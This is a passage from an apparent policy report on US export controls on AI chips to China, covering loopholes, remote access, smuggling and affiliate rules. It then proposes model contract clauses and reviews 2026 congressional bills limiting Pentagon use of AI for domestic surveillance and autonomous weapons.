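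Nvidia planned two other chips for China at the same time. 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* lists the L20's density as 3.13, just under the cut-off of 3.2, and the L2's performance as 1,544, just under 1,600. It is no coincidence that three chips narrowly miss three different cut-offs. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* describes Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". The 2023 rule allowed Nvidia to sell lower-tier chips to China after giving BIS 25 days to object, but these three chips didn't require even that notice.

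The density test also didn't entirely stop buyers from combining small chips such as the L2. Four L2s have a total performance of 6,176, more than an A100. They would be a poor substitute, because each reads its memory at only 300 GB/s, while the fastest A100 reaches 2,039 GB/s.

The H20 reads from its memory at about 4,000 GB/s, and its NVLink runs at 900 GB/s, 50 per cent faster than the limit BIS had just dropped. Memory speed matters most when a trained language model is answering questions, because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights. SemiAnalysis found that one of the new chips was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at answering questions, even though the H100 was far above the thresholds. The formula measured processing performance, which matters more in training, and by 2023 BIS was mainly worried about training.

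### "Designed or marketed" and "specially designed"

The 2023 rule exempts chips with a performance below 4,800 if they are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". This lets makers keep selling graphics cards to people who play video games. A Chinese company could fill a warehouse with such cards and train a model on them, because the exemption depends on how the maker designs and sells the card, not on what the buyer does with it. The words "or marketed" make the exemption harder to abuse, because a maker loses it by advertising a gaming card to data centres.

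BIS has put much more work into another design-based phrase, "specially designed." The Export Administration Regulations, which contain the chip rules, cover many items only if they are specially designed for a controlled purpose or product, such as software specially designed for developing the restricted chips. The phrase is vague in ordinary use. If a bolt fits both a missile and a tractor, an exporter can deny that it is specially designed for the missile, and an official can reply that the engineer who drew it had the missile in mind.

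Since 2013, section 772.1 of the Export Administration Regulations has defined "specially designed" with a two-step test, which export lawyers call "catch and release". The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the control describes. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use in or with a controlled item, so without the second step the definition would cover every screw in a supercomputer.

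The second step releases many parts, accessories and pieces of software, including ordinary fasteners, wire and solder. It also releases a part that is equivalent in function, performance, form and fit to one used in an uncontrolled product that is or was in production. It can also release a part if its developers intended it for both controlled and uncontrolled products, or for no particular product.

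Suppose a company makes a cooling fan for a controlled supercomputer. The first step covers the fan. If the company also sells an equivalent fan for office servers, the second step exempts it. If the company developed the fan only for the supercomputer and nobody uses an equivalent elsewhere, the fan stays controlled, even if a hobbyist could fit it into a home computer.

The definition replaces most of the argument about the word "specially" with facts that an official can check, such as whether an equivalent part is on sale. Some releases still depend on what the developers intended, but a company has to support its claim with documents from the time of development. Those documents are stronger evidence than an army's later statement that it fired white phosphorus only for smoke. However, "peculiarly responsible" remains vague, and the test is long. Complexity causes problems, as a commenter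 on the 2022 chip rule warned BIS. Small companies that can't understand the rules may break them by accident or abandon legitimate sales to be safe.

### Renting chips abroad

A chip's specifications don't affect who uses it after it is installed. A Chinese company can rent H200s in a Malaysian data centre, send its data over the internet and download a trained model without any chip entering China. In its 2023 rule, BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad. BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries, but its main step on renting was to ask cloud companies and others for comments.

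BIS addressed renting directly three years later. In a press release, BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

The rule restricts the supply of chips to the data centre. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing power is significant when the chips available to such customers have a combined total processing performance above 12 million.

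A data centre could rent out 757 of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies without crossing that threshold. Nvidia advertises the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This is the doubled figure, so the rule counts about 989.5, and each chip's performance is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which together would have a performance of about 32 million.

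An operator might try to offer 757 chips at each of three sites. The rule adds the sites together if they are "linked", meaning networked to share work as a unified whole. Unlinked sites would each have their own allowance, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers. Separation would make it much harder to train one large model across the sites, but a company could easily run a finished model at each site and divide customers' questions among them.

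"Knowledge" is a mental-state qualifier, but a stronger one than "intentionally" in OpenAI's Pentagon contract. The export regulations define it to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. The rule also covers later changes of use. A data centre that buys chips for Malaysian hospitals and then rents them to a Chinese company may need a licence for the change, even if it took no part in the original export.

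Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable, so companies that rented out chips before November may dispute whether they used a loophole or broke the law.

### Foreign subsidiaries and the affiliates rule

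BIS has two rules about ownership that are easy to confuse. Under the first, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another embargoed country. An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell H200s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, even if the chips will stay there.

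A careless repeal almost reopened this gap. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a new system of controls on chips and AI models, and moved the ownership requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system. Exporters then asked whether the older ownership requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, confirmed that it did. In the intervening year, a company could have argued that the restriction had lapsed, although nobody had decided to drop it.

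The Entity List names foreign companies and other organizations that need special permission to receive American goods. Its restrictions traditionally did not extend automatically to separately incorporated subsidiaries, so a listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name and have it place the orders. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company that listed organizations own by 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. The rule adds their stakes together, so two listed companies with 25 per cent each are enough. Anthropic's terms of service have a similar test.

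The affiliates rule lasted about six weeks. Federal Register (2025) records its suspension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. Days before the suspension was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. The gap now remains because the government has suspended the BIS rule that would close it, not because of a drafting mistake.

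The suspension doesn't let a Chinese company's subsidiary buy H200s, because the first rule still applies. The suspension matters more for goods that need a licence only because the buyer is on the Entity List, such as less powerful chips and ordinary server parts.

### Smuggling through third countries

Designing the H20 was legal, but smuggling chips is a crime under any reading of the rules. A smuggler might set up a company in Malaysia, order servers containing H200s, claim that they are for a local data centre, and ship them to China under a false label. Clearer wording can still make smuggling easier to detect.

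The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, and restores earlier requirements for other countries. Gonzalez (2026), in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*, presents the rule as a response to the diversion of chips. The licence requirement lets BIS investigate a Malaysian company before it receives the chips. The company can still lie on its application, and honest Malaysian buyers now have to wait for approval too.

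Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and returned less than two weeks later. On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the November rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang. Her title uses the word "loophole" loosely, as people often do. The rule closes a loophole for rented chips, but for smuggled chips it adds a check on conduct that was already illegal.

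Some legal avoidance is almost impossible to prevent. US citizens and permanent residents need a licence to help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. A commenter on the 2022 rule said there was "a very clear loophole" because these people could give up their nationality and take the job. BIS replied that it "highly discourages" this but has no authority over immigration.

### The H20 and H200 licences

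In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so it addressed the features that the 2023 formula had left out. The government then reversed course. Nvidia said in July that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

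In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. According to the Compute Law Blog, the change applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s, is well within both limits, while Nvidia's later B200 exceeds them.

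The new policy has conditions that don't depend on a chip's specifications. According to the Federal Register (2026), a seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States. A qualified outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country. The Chinese buyer must also use "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

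The limit on quantity addresses a basic weakness of per-chip thresholds. The 2023 rule did not limit how many H20s a company could buy, and seven H20s have more total processing performance than one H200. But a Chinese company can now apply for chips with more than three times the performance that put the A100 in the upper tier. The government made this change openly, and Congress and the public can judge it on its merits, so it is not a loophole.

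### Whether the thresholds worked

A numerical threshold lets exporters and officials get the same answer from the same data sheet. If the rule had instead banned chips "useful for training advanced military AI", Nvidia would have had to guess which products BIS had in mind. BIS could have applied such a standard to the H20 at once, but it would also have faced constant disputes, and cautious companies might have stopped selling harmless chips. The government has little basis for objecting that Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits, since BIS published the cut-offs and discussed them extensively with its technical advisory committees, which include people from industry.

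Critics answer that chipmakers will design chips to fall just under any published threshold. The A800 and the H20 support this, and Nvidia brought out new chips faster than BIS revised its rules. BIS took a year to replace the 2022 limits. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia had samples of its next chips by November 2023, weeks after BIS published the new limits. Problems at server manufacturers then delayed the H20 by a few months, but BIS didn't restrict it until April 2025.

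The controls may have slowed Chinese developers despite the loopholes. A company that wants the processing performance of 1,000 H200s needs nearly 6,700 H20s, along with the servers, electricity and networking to run them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's V3 model can be cited as evidence for or against a slowdown. The company trained a strong model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to get past the first rule, but its engineers had to work around the chips' slower connections.

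Nobody can say with much confidence how many months the controls delayed Chinese companies, because those companies also had rented chips, smuggled chips and stocks bought before each rule took effect. The controls may also have encouraged China to make its own chips, as a member of Congress warned BIS in 2023 on behalf of a constituent. Still, the H20 was far worse than the H200 for training, which put buyers who could get only the H20 at a disadvantage. The thresholds therefore restricted what they measured, but they did much less to limit the running of finished models, because BIS left memory bandwidth out of the formula.

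## Drafting practices that would make limits on AI use hold

Most of the gaps in these contracts, laws and treaties have known remedies. Tax and export rules forbid schemes whose purpose is to escape them, and some bills introduced in Congress in 2026 describe surveillance more fully than OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon does. Tighter wording takes time, costs money or reduces flexibility, and the customer may refuse to sign it. It also can't stop a customer who breaks the contract and hides the breach, so drafters have to consider how to detect breaches as well as how to define terms.

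### A replacement surveillance clause

An AI company could propose the following invented clause in place of the surveillance terms that OpenAI published. "The System" is the company's AI model.

> 1. The Department shall not use the System to identify, locate, profile, score or rank a protected person, or to map that person's movements, contacts or beliefs. This applies to a single query as well as to continuous monitoring, and to data from any source, including purchased data and data the Department already holds.
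>
> 2. A protected person is anyone in the United States, and any US citizen or permanent resident elsewhere.
>
> 3. The Department breaches paragraph 1 if it intends a forbidden result, knows that the result is likely, or consciously ignores a substantial risk of it.
>
> 4. Paragraph 1 applies even where the law permits the use. A later change in a law or policy, or in the Department's reading of one, does not widen what this clause permits.
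>
> 5. The only exceptions are (a) a use that a court has authorized by a warrant naming the person, (b) a use the person has agreed to in writing, and (c) a search lasting up to 72 hours for someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Department shall notify the Auditor of each such use within five days.
>
> 6. The Department shall not make any arrangement if a main purpose of the arrangement is to obtain a result that paragraph 1 forbids. Examples include splitting a task into harmless-looking parts and asking another agency to run it.
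>
> 7. Before giving another agency or a contractor access to the System or its results, the Department shall obtain that body's written agreement to this clause. The Department is responsible for that body's breaches.
>
> 8. This clause prevails over every other term of the agreement, including any term that allows all lawful uses.
>
> 9. The Department shall keep a complete log of requests and answers for five years. The parties shall jointly appoint an Auditor with the necessary security clearance, and neither party may dismiss the Auditor alone. The Auditor may inspect the log at any time.
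>
> 10. If the Auditor reports a probable breach, the Department shall stop that use until an arbitrator with the same clearance decides the matter. The arbitrator shall decide within 14 days. If the arbitrator finds a breach, the Department shall delete the results and the Supplier may block further use of that kind. After a second breach, the Supplier may end the agreement.
>
> 11. The parties shall publish this clause and any agreed interpretation of it. Neither party may rely on an unpublished interpretation.

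### The act, the people and the state of mind

Paragraph 1 avoids the word "surveillance", which officials can read as covering only the collection of communications, and instead lists what an analyst might do with someone's data. The closest model is Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that would stop the Pentagon from using AI to "acquire, collect, ingest, retain, query, correlate, analyze, or disseminate" information about certain people for listed purposes, such as tracking them, giving them a threat score or compiling a dossier. Because the list includes "analyze", an agency could not escape the ban by calling its work analysis. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some evidence that broad definitions work, since its ban covered Novichok agents before they were on any list.

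A broad definition may forbid harmless work. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, recommends a narrower one for Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, covering only the covert acquisition of data. The model could then analyze whatever the government already lawfully holds. His reason is that a ban on processing large datasets could prevent studies of vaccination or disease. Paragraph 1 mostly avoids that problem, since a count of vaccinated people in each county identifies nobody. Wittes's definition would also let the Pentagon analyze location records it had lawfully bought, which was one of Anthropic's main concerns.

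A limit can prohibit the right acts and still fail because it protects too few people. Gillibrand's bill protects "a United States person located in the United States", which leaves out an American citizen in Berlin and a Korean student in Ohio, both of whom paragraph 2 covers.

Her list also applies only to work done "for the purpose of" tracking, scoring and so on, so the analyst mapping the foreign arms dealer's contacts could still call the 3,000 Americans incidental. Under paragraph 3, knowing that they would appear on the map is enough for a breach. An analyst who mistypes one name does not breach it unless he ignored an obvious risk. US exporters already work under a similar definition of knowledge, which suggests that large organizations can comply with one. But many foreign datasets include data about some Americans, so the Pentagon would need software that removes or masks that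 data before an analyst sees the results.

### Current law and the list of exceptions

Phrases such as "consistent with applicable laws" can reduce a ban to a reminder of existing law. Bills can have the same defect. In June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). It would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used", but the same sentence ends "except for activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The bill summary by Coons and Reed (2026) leaves out that exception.

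The Pentagon considers its purchases of location data lawful, so it could argue that the exception covers analyzing that data. A judge might resist that reading because it leaves so little of the ban, and might look for a law that actually authorizes the monitoring. The senators could have removed the doubt by writing "except where a statute expressly authorizes the use".

A company that accepts "existing law" as its limit may not know what it is accepting. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never publicly explained how buying such data complies with the Fourth Amendment, despite years of questions from members of Congress.

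Drafters who have to refer to another text can at least specify the version by date. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) requires most uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09 "dated January 25, 2023". The rewrite of the directive that President Trump ordered in June would therefore not loosen the requirement. But improvements to the directive wouldn't apply either. Paragraph 4 is more flexible, because it only prevents later changes from widening the permitted uses.

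Paragraph 5 closes the list of exceptions and makes the Department report each use of one. Congress already requires something similar for autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a guide to the AI provisions of the annual defence bill, that the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, giving its reason and how long it expects the waiver to last. They recommend another notice whenever a waiver runs longer than expected, because otherwise it could continue for years without anyone in Congress looking at it.

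Reporting can reveal that an exception is being used more often, though it doesn't prevent misuse by itself. The government publishes how often the FBI uses the litigation exception under Section 702, so outsiders know that the FBI used it almost ten times as often in 2025 as in 2024.

### Evasion, contractors and precedence

Tax authorities have long experience with anti-circumvention clauses. Under a 2010 US law, a transaction that seems designed to save tax can lose its tax benefits unless it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and has a substantial purpose besides saving tax. The European Union's 2016 directive on tax avoidance covers artificial arrangements even if the tax advantage is only "one of the main purposes". US export regulations also forbid any action intended to evade them.

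Paragraph 6 follows the European test. Gillibrand's bill, which has a weaker test, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI on purchased, public or leaked data "for the primary purpose of circumventing" legal protections. An official could admit that he wanted to avoid applying for a warrant but say that his primary reason for buying the data was speed, an answer that would not be enough under paragraph 6.

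Tests of purpose make honest people less certain about what they may do, and tax lawyers can argue for years over what a client was trying to achieve. An analyst might split a long job into ten queries because the model handles short ones better. The examples in paragraph 6 help a little, and a log would show whether the analyst had hidden the connection between the queries.

Paragraph 7 prevents the Department from giving the system to someone who never agreed to the ban, as the Ministry in the invented contract did when it gave the police a login. The requirement could delay work with allies in an emergency, although the Department could collect the signatures in advance.

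Paragraph 8 is easy to write but may be the hardest to negotiate, because Pentagon policy calls for an any-lawful-use clause in every AI contract. Without paragraph 8, that clause could cancel everything else on the list.

### Auditors, disputes and publication

A supplier can't enforce a ban if it never learns of a breach. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and Microsoft learned from a newspaper what Israel's military was storing on its servers. The log and the auditor in paragraph 9 address this without letting the supplier's own staff read classified requests.

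Gillibrand's bill would require records "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review" before the Pentagon deploys its riskiest AI applications. But it gives suppliers no access to those records. Its main reporting duty for suppliers instead requires them to tell the Pentagon about matters such as stolen models and dangerous behaviour by the AI.

An auditor also needs a budget that the audited organization can't cut. The Senate's draft defence bill would require a Pentagon testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected under realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

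Paragraph 10 matters because ambiguity favours whoever is already using the system. A supplier that suspends service over a disputed query and then loses in court could owe large damages, so it may do nothing even when it is probably right. A quick ruling from an arbitrator reduces that risk. There is a precedent in British construction law, which since the 1990s has let either party to most building contracts ask for an adjudicator's decision, normally within 28 days, that binds both sides until a court or arbitrator rules. The pause under paragraph 10 affects only the disputed use, though the Pentagon would object to pausing anything during a war.

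The ABM Treaty and the phone records programme both suggest that publication helps, because opponents could challenge a new interpretation only once they knew about it. Governments often have good reasons to keep contract terms secret, but those reasons are weaker for a promise about what the Pentagon won't do to Americans, because a foreign spy would learn little from it.

### Five requests under the old and new wording

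The first four requests below develop situations that Laperruque raises. The fifth comes from Wittes.

| Request | OpenAI's amended wording | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| "Flag unusual journeys in this month of phone data from the Texas border", using a broker's records | Unclear. The Pentagon could say that it was looking for smugglers and that any Americans were incidental | Forbidden, because the analyst knows that the search will locate people in the United States |
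| "Profile everyone who posts on this American message board", using public posts | Unclear. One set of profiles may not be "monitoring", and the sentence on purchased data does not mention free data | Forbidden |
| "Score these protest organizers for risk of violence", before troops deploy to a US city | Unclear. Scoring may not be "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" | Forbidden |
| "Search our stored messages for this American's name", from the NSA to an Army unit | Probably allowed, if searching stored messages isn't surveillance | Forbidden without a warrant, consent or an emergency |
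| "Match faces at the Pentagon's entrance against this list of known terrorists" | Probably allowed | Forbidden |

The last result comes from a mistake in the new clause, since few people would object to that check. Gillibrand's bill might make the same mistake. Its exception for protecting military sites requires a "specific, credible, and articulable threat", but guards screen visitors every day without such a threat. A better exception would let guards compare the faces of people entering a military site with a fixed list, as long as they deleted every face that didn't match.

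Wittes gives another example of a problem, and this one is harder to fix. Before bombing an area, the military might want to know where Americans live in it. Paragraph 1 forbids locating them, and the emergency exception might not apply while commanders are still deciding whether to attack. An exception limited to planning attacks abroad would be safer than one for any search "for the person's own protection", because an official could describe watching a protest as protecting the protesters.

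### An autonomous weapons clause

A short clause on weapons could use the same methods:

> The Department shall not use lethal force against a target that the System selected or recommended unless a named person has examined that target, had enough time and information to reject it, and approved the attack. The only exception is the defence of a specified place, ship or aircraft against incoming missiles, shells or uncrewed drones, while an operator can stop the System.

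The word "recommended" makes the clause cover targeting systems such as Israel's Lavender. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) also covers AI that helps to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". The clause states the exception for missile defence in advance, so no commander would have to telephone the supplier during an attack. Gillibrand's bill has a similar exception for systems that defend a site or vehicle against "materiel" targets, a term it defines to exclude people. Wittes points out that even this use can be lethal, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill someone on the ground.

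"Enough time" is a standard, so the parties could argue about it, but the log would at least record it if an officer approved forty targets in ten minutes. The clause could also put the Pentagon at a disadvantage, because an enemy that lets its drones choose their own targets will act faster than a military that has to approve each of several hundred strikes.

### The bills of 2026

A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. By July, members of both parties had introduced bills on military AI, but the bills' wording on weapons is mostly looser than the clause above.

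Slotkin's bill, introduced on 17 March, would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The Secretary of Defense could personally waive the ban for up to a year at a time, after certifying that the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing the same job. He would have to notify Congress within five days. On surveillance, the bill would require "an individualized, articulable legal basis" before the Pentagon uses AI to monitor or profile people in the United States. That is stronger than "all lawful uses" because an official would need a reason connected to a particular person, though no judge would have to approve it.

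Gillibrand's bill of 2 June is the strictest. It would ban autonomous weapons, with listed exceptions, and require a senior official's written approval for each high-risk use of AI. The Pentagon would usually have to notify Congress 15 days before deploying a new category of such uses.

The Coons–Reed bill would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines two levels only by how much harm the weapon could do if it failed, without specifying in the definition what a person has to do at either level, although other parts of the bill require monitoring and a way to switch the weapon off. The bill's review requirements don't apply to a weapon that works without continuous monitoring if the Secretary finds it safer than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objects within 30 days.

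Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Responsibility can be weaker than control, since a commander can be responsible for an attack she had no chance to stop.

On 16 July, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026). According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), any intentionally lethal use of an AI weapon would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" would let the Pentagon choose oversight, probably the least demanding of the three. A more concrete provision would require commanders, for the first five years, to check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI. Missile defence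 would be exempt.

The annual defence bill is the most likely route into law, because Congress passes one every year. Slotkin told NOTUS she expected the Senate version to include her text. The Senate Armed Services Committee instead relied mainly on the Coons–Reed bill, with substantial parts of Kelly's, in *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Bloomberg Law reports that the draft would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association finds the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

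The House version would require the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and include procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. By 15 October the full House had passed its version and the Senate committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that any detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to correct whatever works badly.

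### Reasons to accept looser wording

A customer who dislikes a strict clause can buy from someone else, leaving the clause with no effect. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic. A company with little bargaining power should probably give up the right to end the agreement before it gives up paragraphs 1, 4 or 8, because without those three there would be little left to enforce. Suppliers could all insist on the same minimum terms, but competitors who coordinate their terms risk breaking antitrust law, which makes legislation more attractive.

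Vague wording can also make agreement possible. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, which may help explain why the Senate committee's Republican majority accepted a text that Democrats had written around the phrase. The same text contains concrete requirements for testing and for records of how a weapon selects targets. Vague wording does more harm in a classified contract, where the customer usually decides alone what it means, than in an agreement where a neutral party will later decide or the parties can vote, as they did on aerosols under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

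Nobody can foresee every situation and write it into a contract, so economists who study incomplete contracts, such as Oliver Hart, pay close attention to who has the right to decide when the contract doesn't cover one. On this view, the arbitrator in paragraph 10 may do more good than another page of definitions. Kaplow's work on rules and standards helps to show where detail is still useful, since a precise rule is worth writing when the same question comes up often. Precise rules therefore suit searches, since analysts may run thousands of similar ones a day, better than hostage rescues, which are rare and different each time.

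Inspection can also expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. Often no arrangement does both, so states keep arming. A log of the Pentagon's requests would show an enemy what the military was worried about. The problem is milder between a government and a company in its own country, because the auditor can hold a clearance and the log can stay on the government's network. It would be much harder to solve in a treaty between the United States and China.

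### Searching for loopholes with language models

Drafters can use AI to look for gaps before they sign. In *Shelter Check* (2022), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed that governments use AI to find tax avoidance strategies, so that lawmakers could block them before taxpayers used them. In *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), Sadler and Sherburn tested language models on puzzles about flaws in legislation. They concluded that the models of the time could not reliably find serious flaws, but that later models might. Models have since improved a great deal, so that result probably understates what they can do now.

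A company could give a model the draft clause and a list of uses the company wants to prevent, and ask it to argue, as the customer's lawyer, that the clause allows each use. This might reveal a gap in paragraph 1, which protects individual people. The Department could ask the system to score every city block for hostility to the army, and say it had not scored any person. Adding "or a group small enough to identify its members" would close part of the gap, though the parties would then have to decide how small the group must be.

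A lawyer still has to check the results, because models can invent cases or propose readings that no court would accept. The customer can run the same search for longer, because it can keep looking after both sides have signed.
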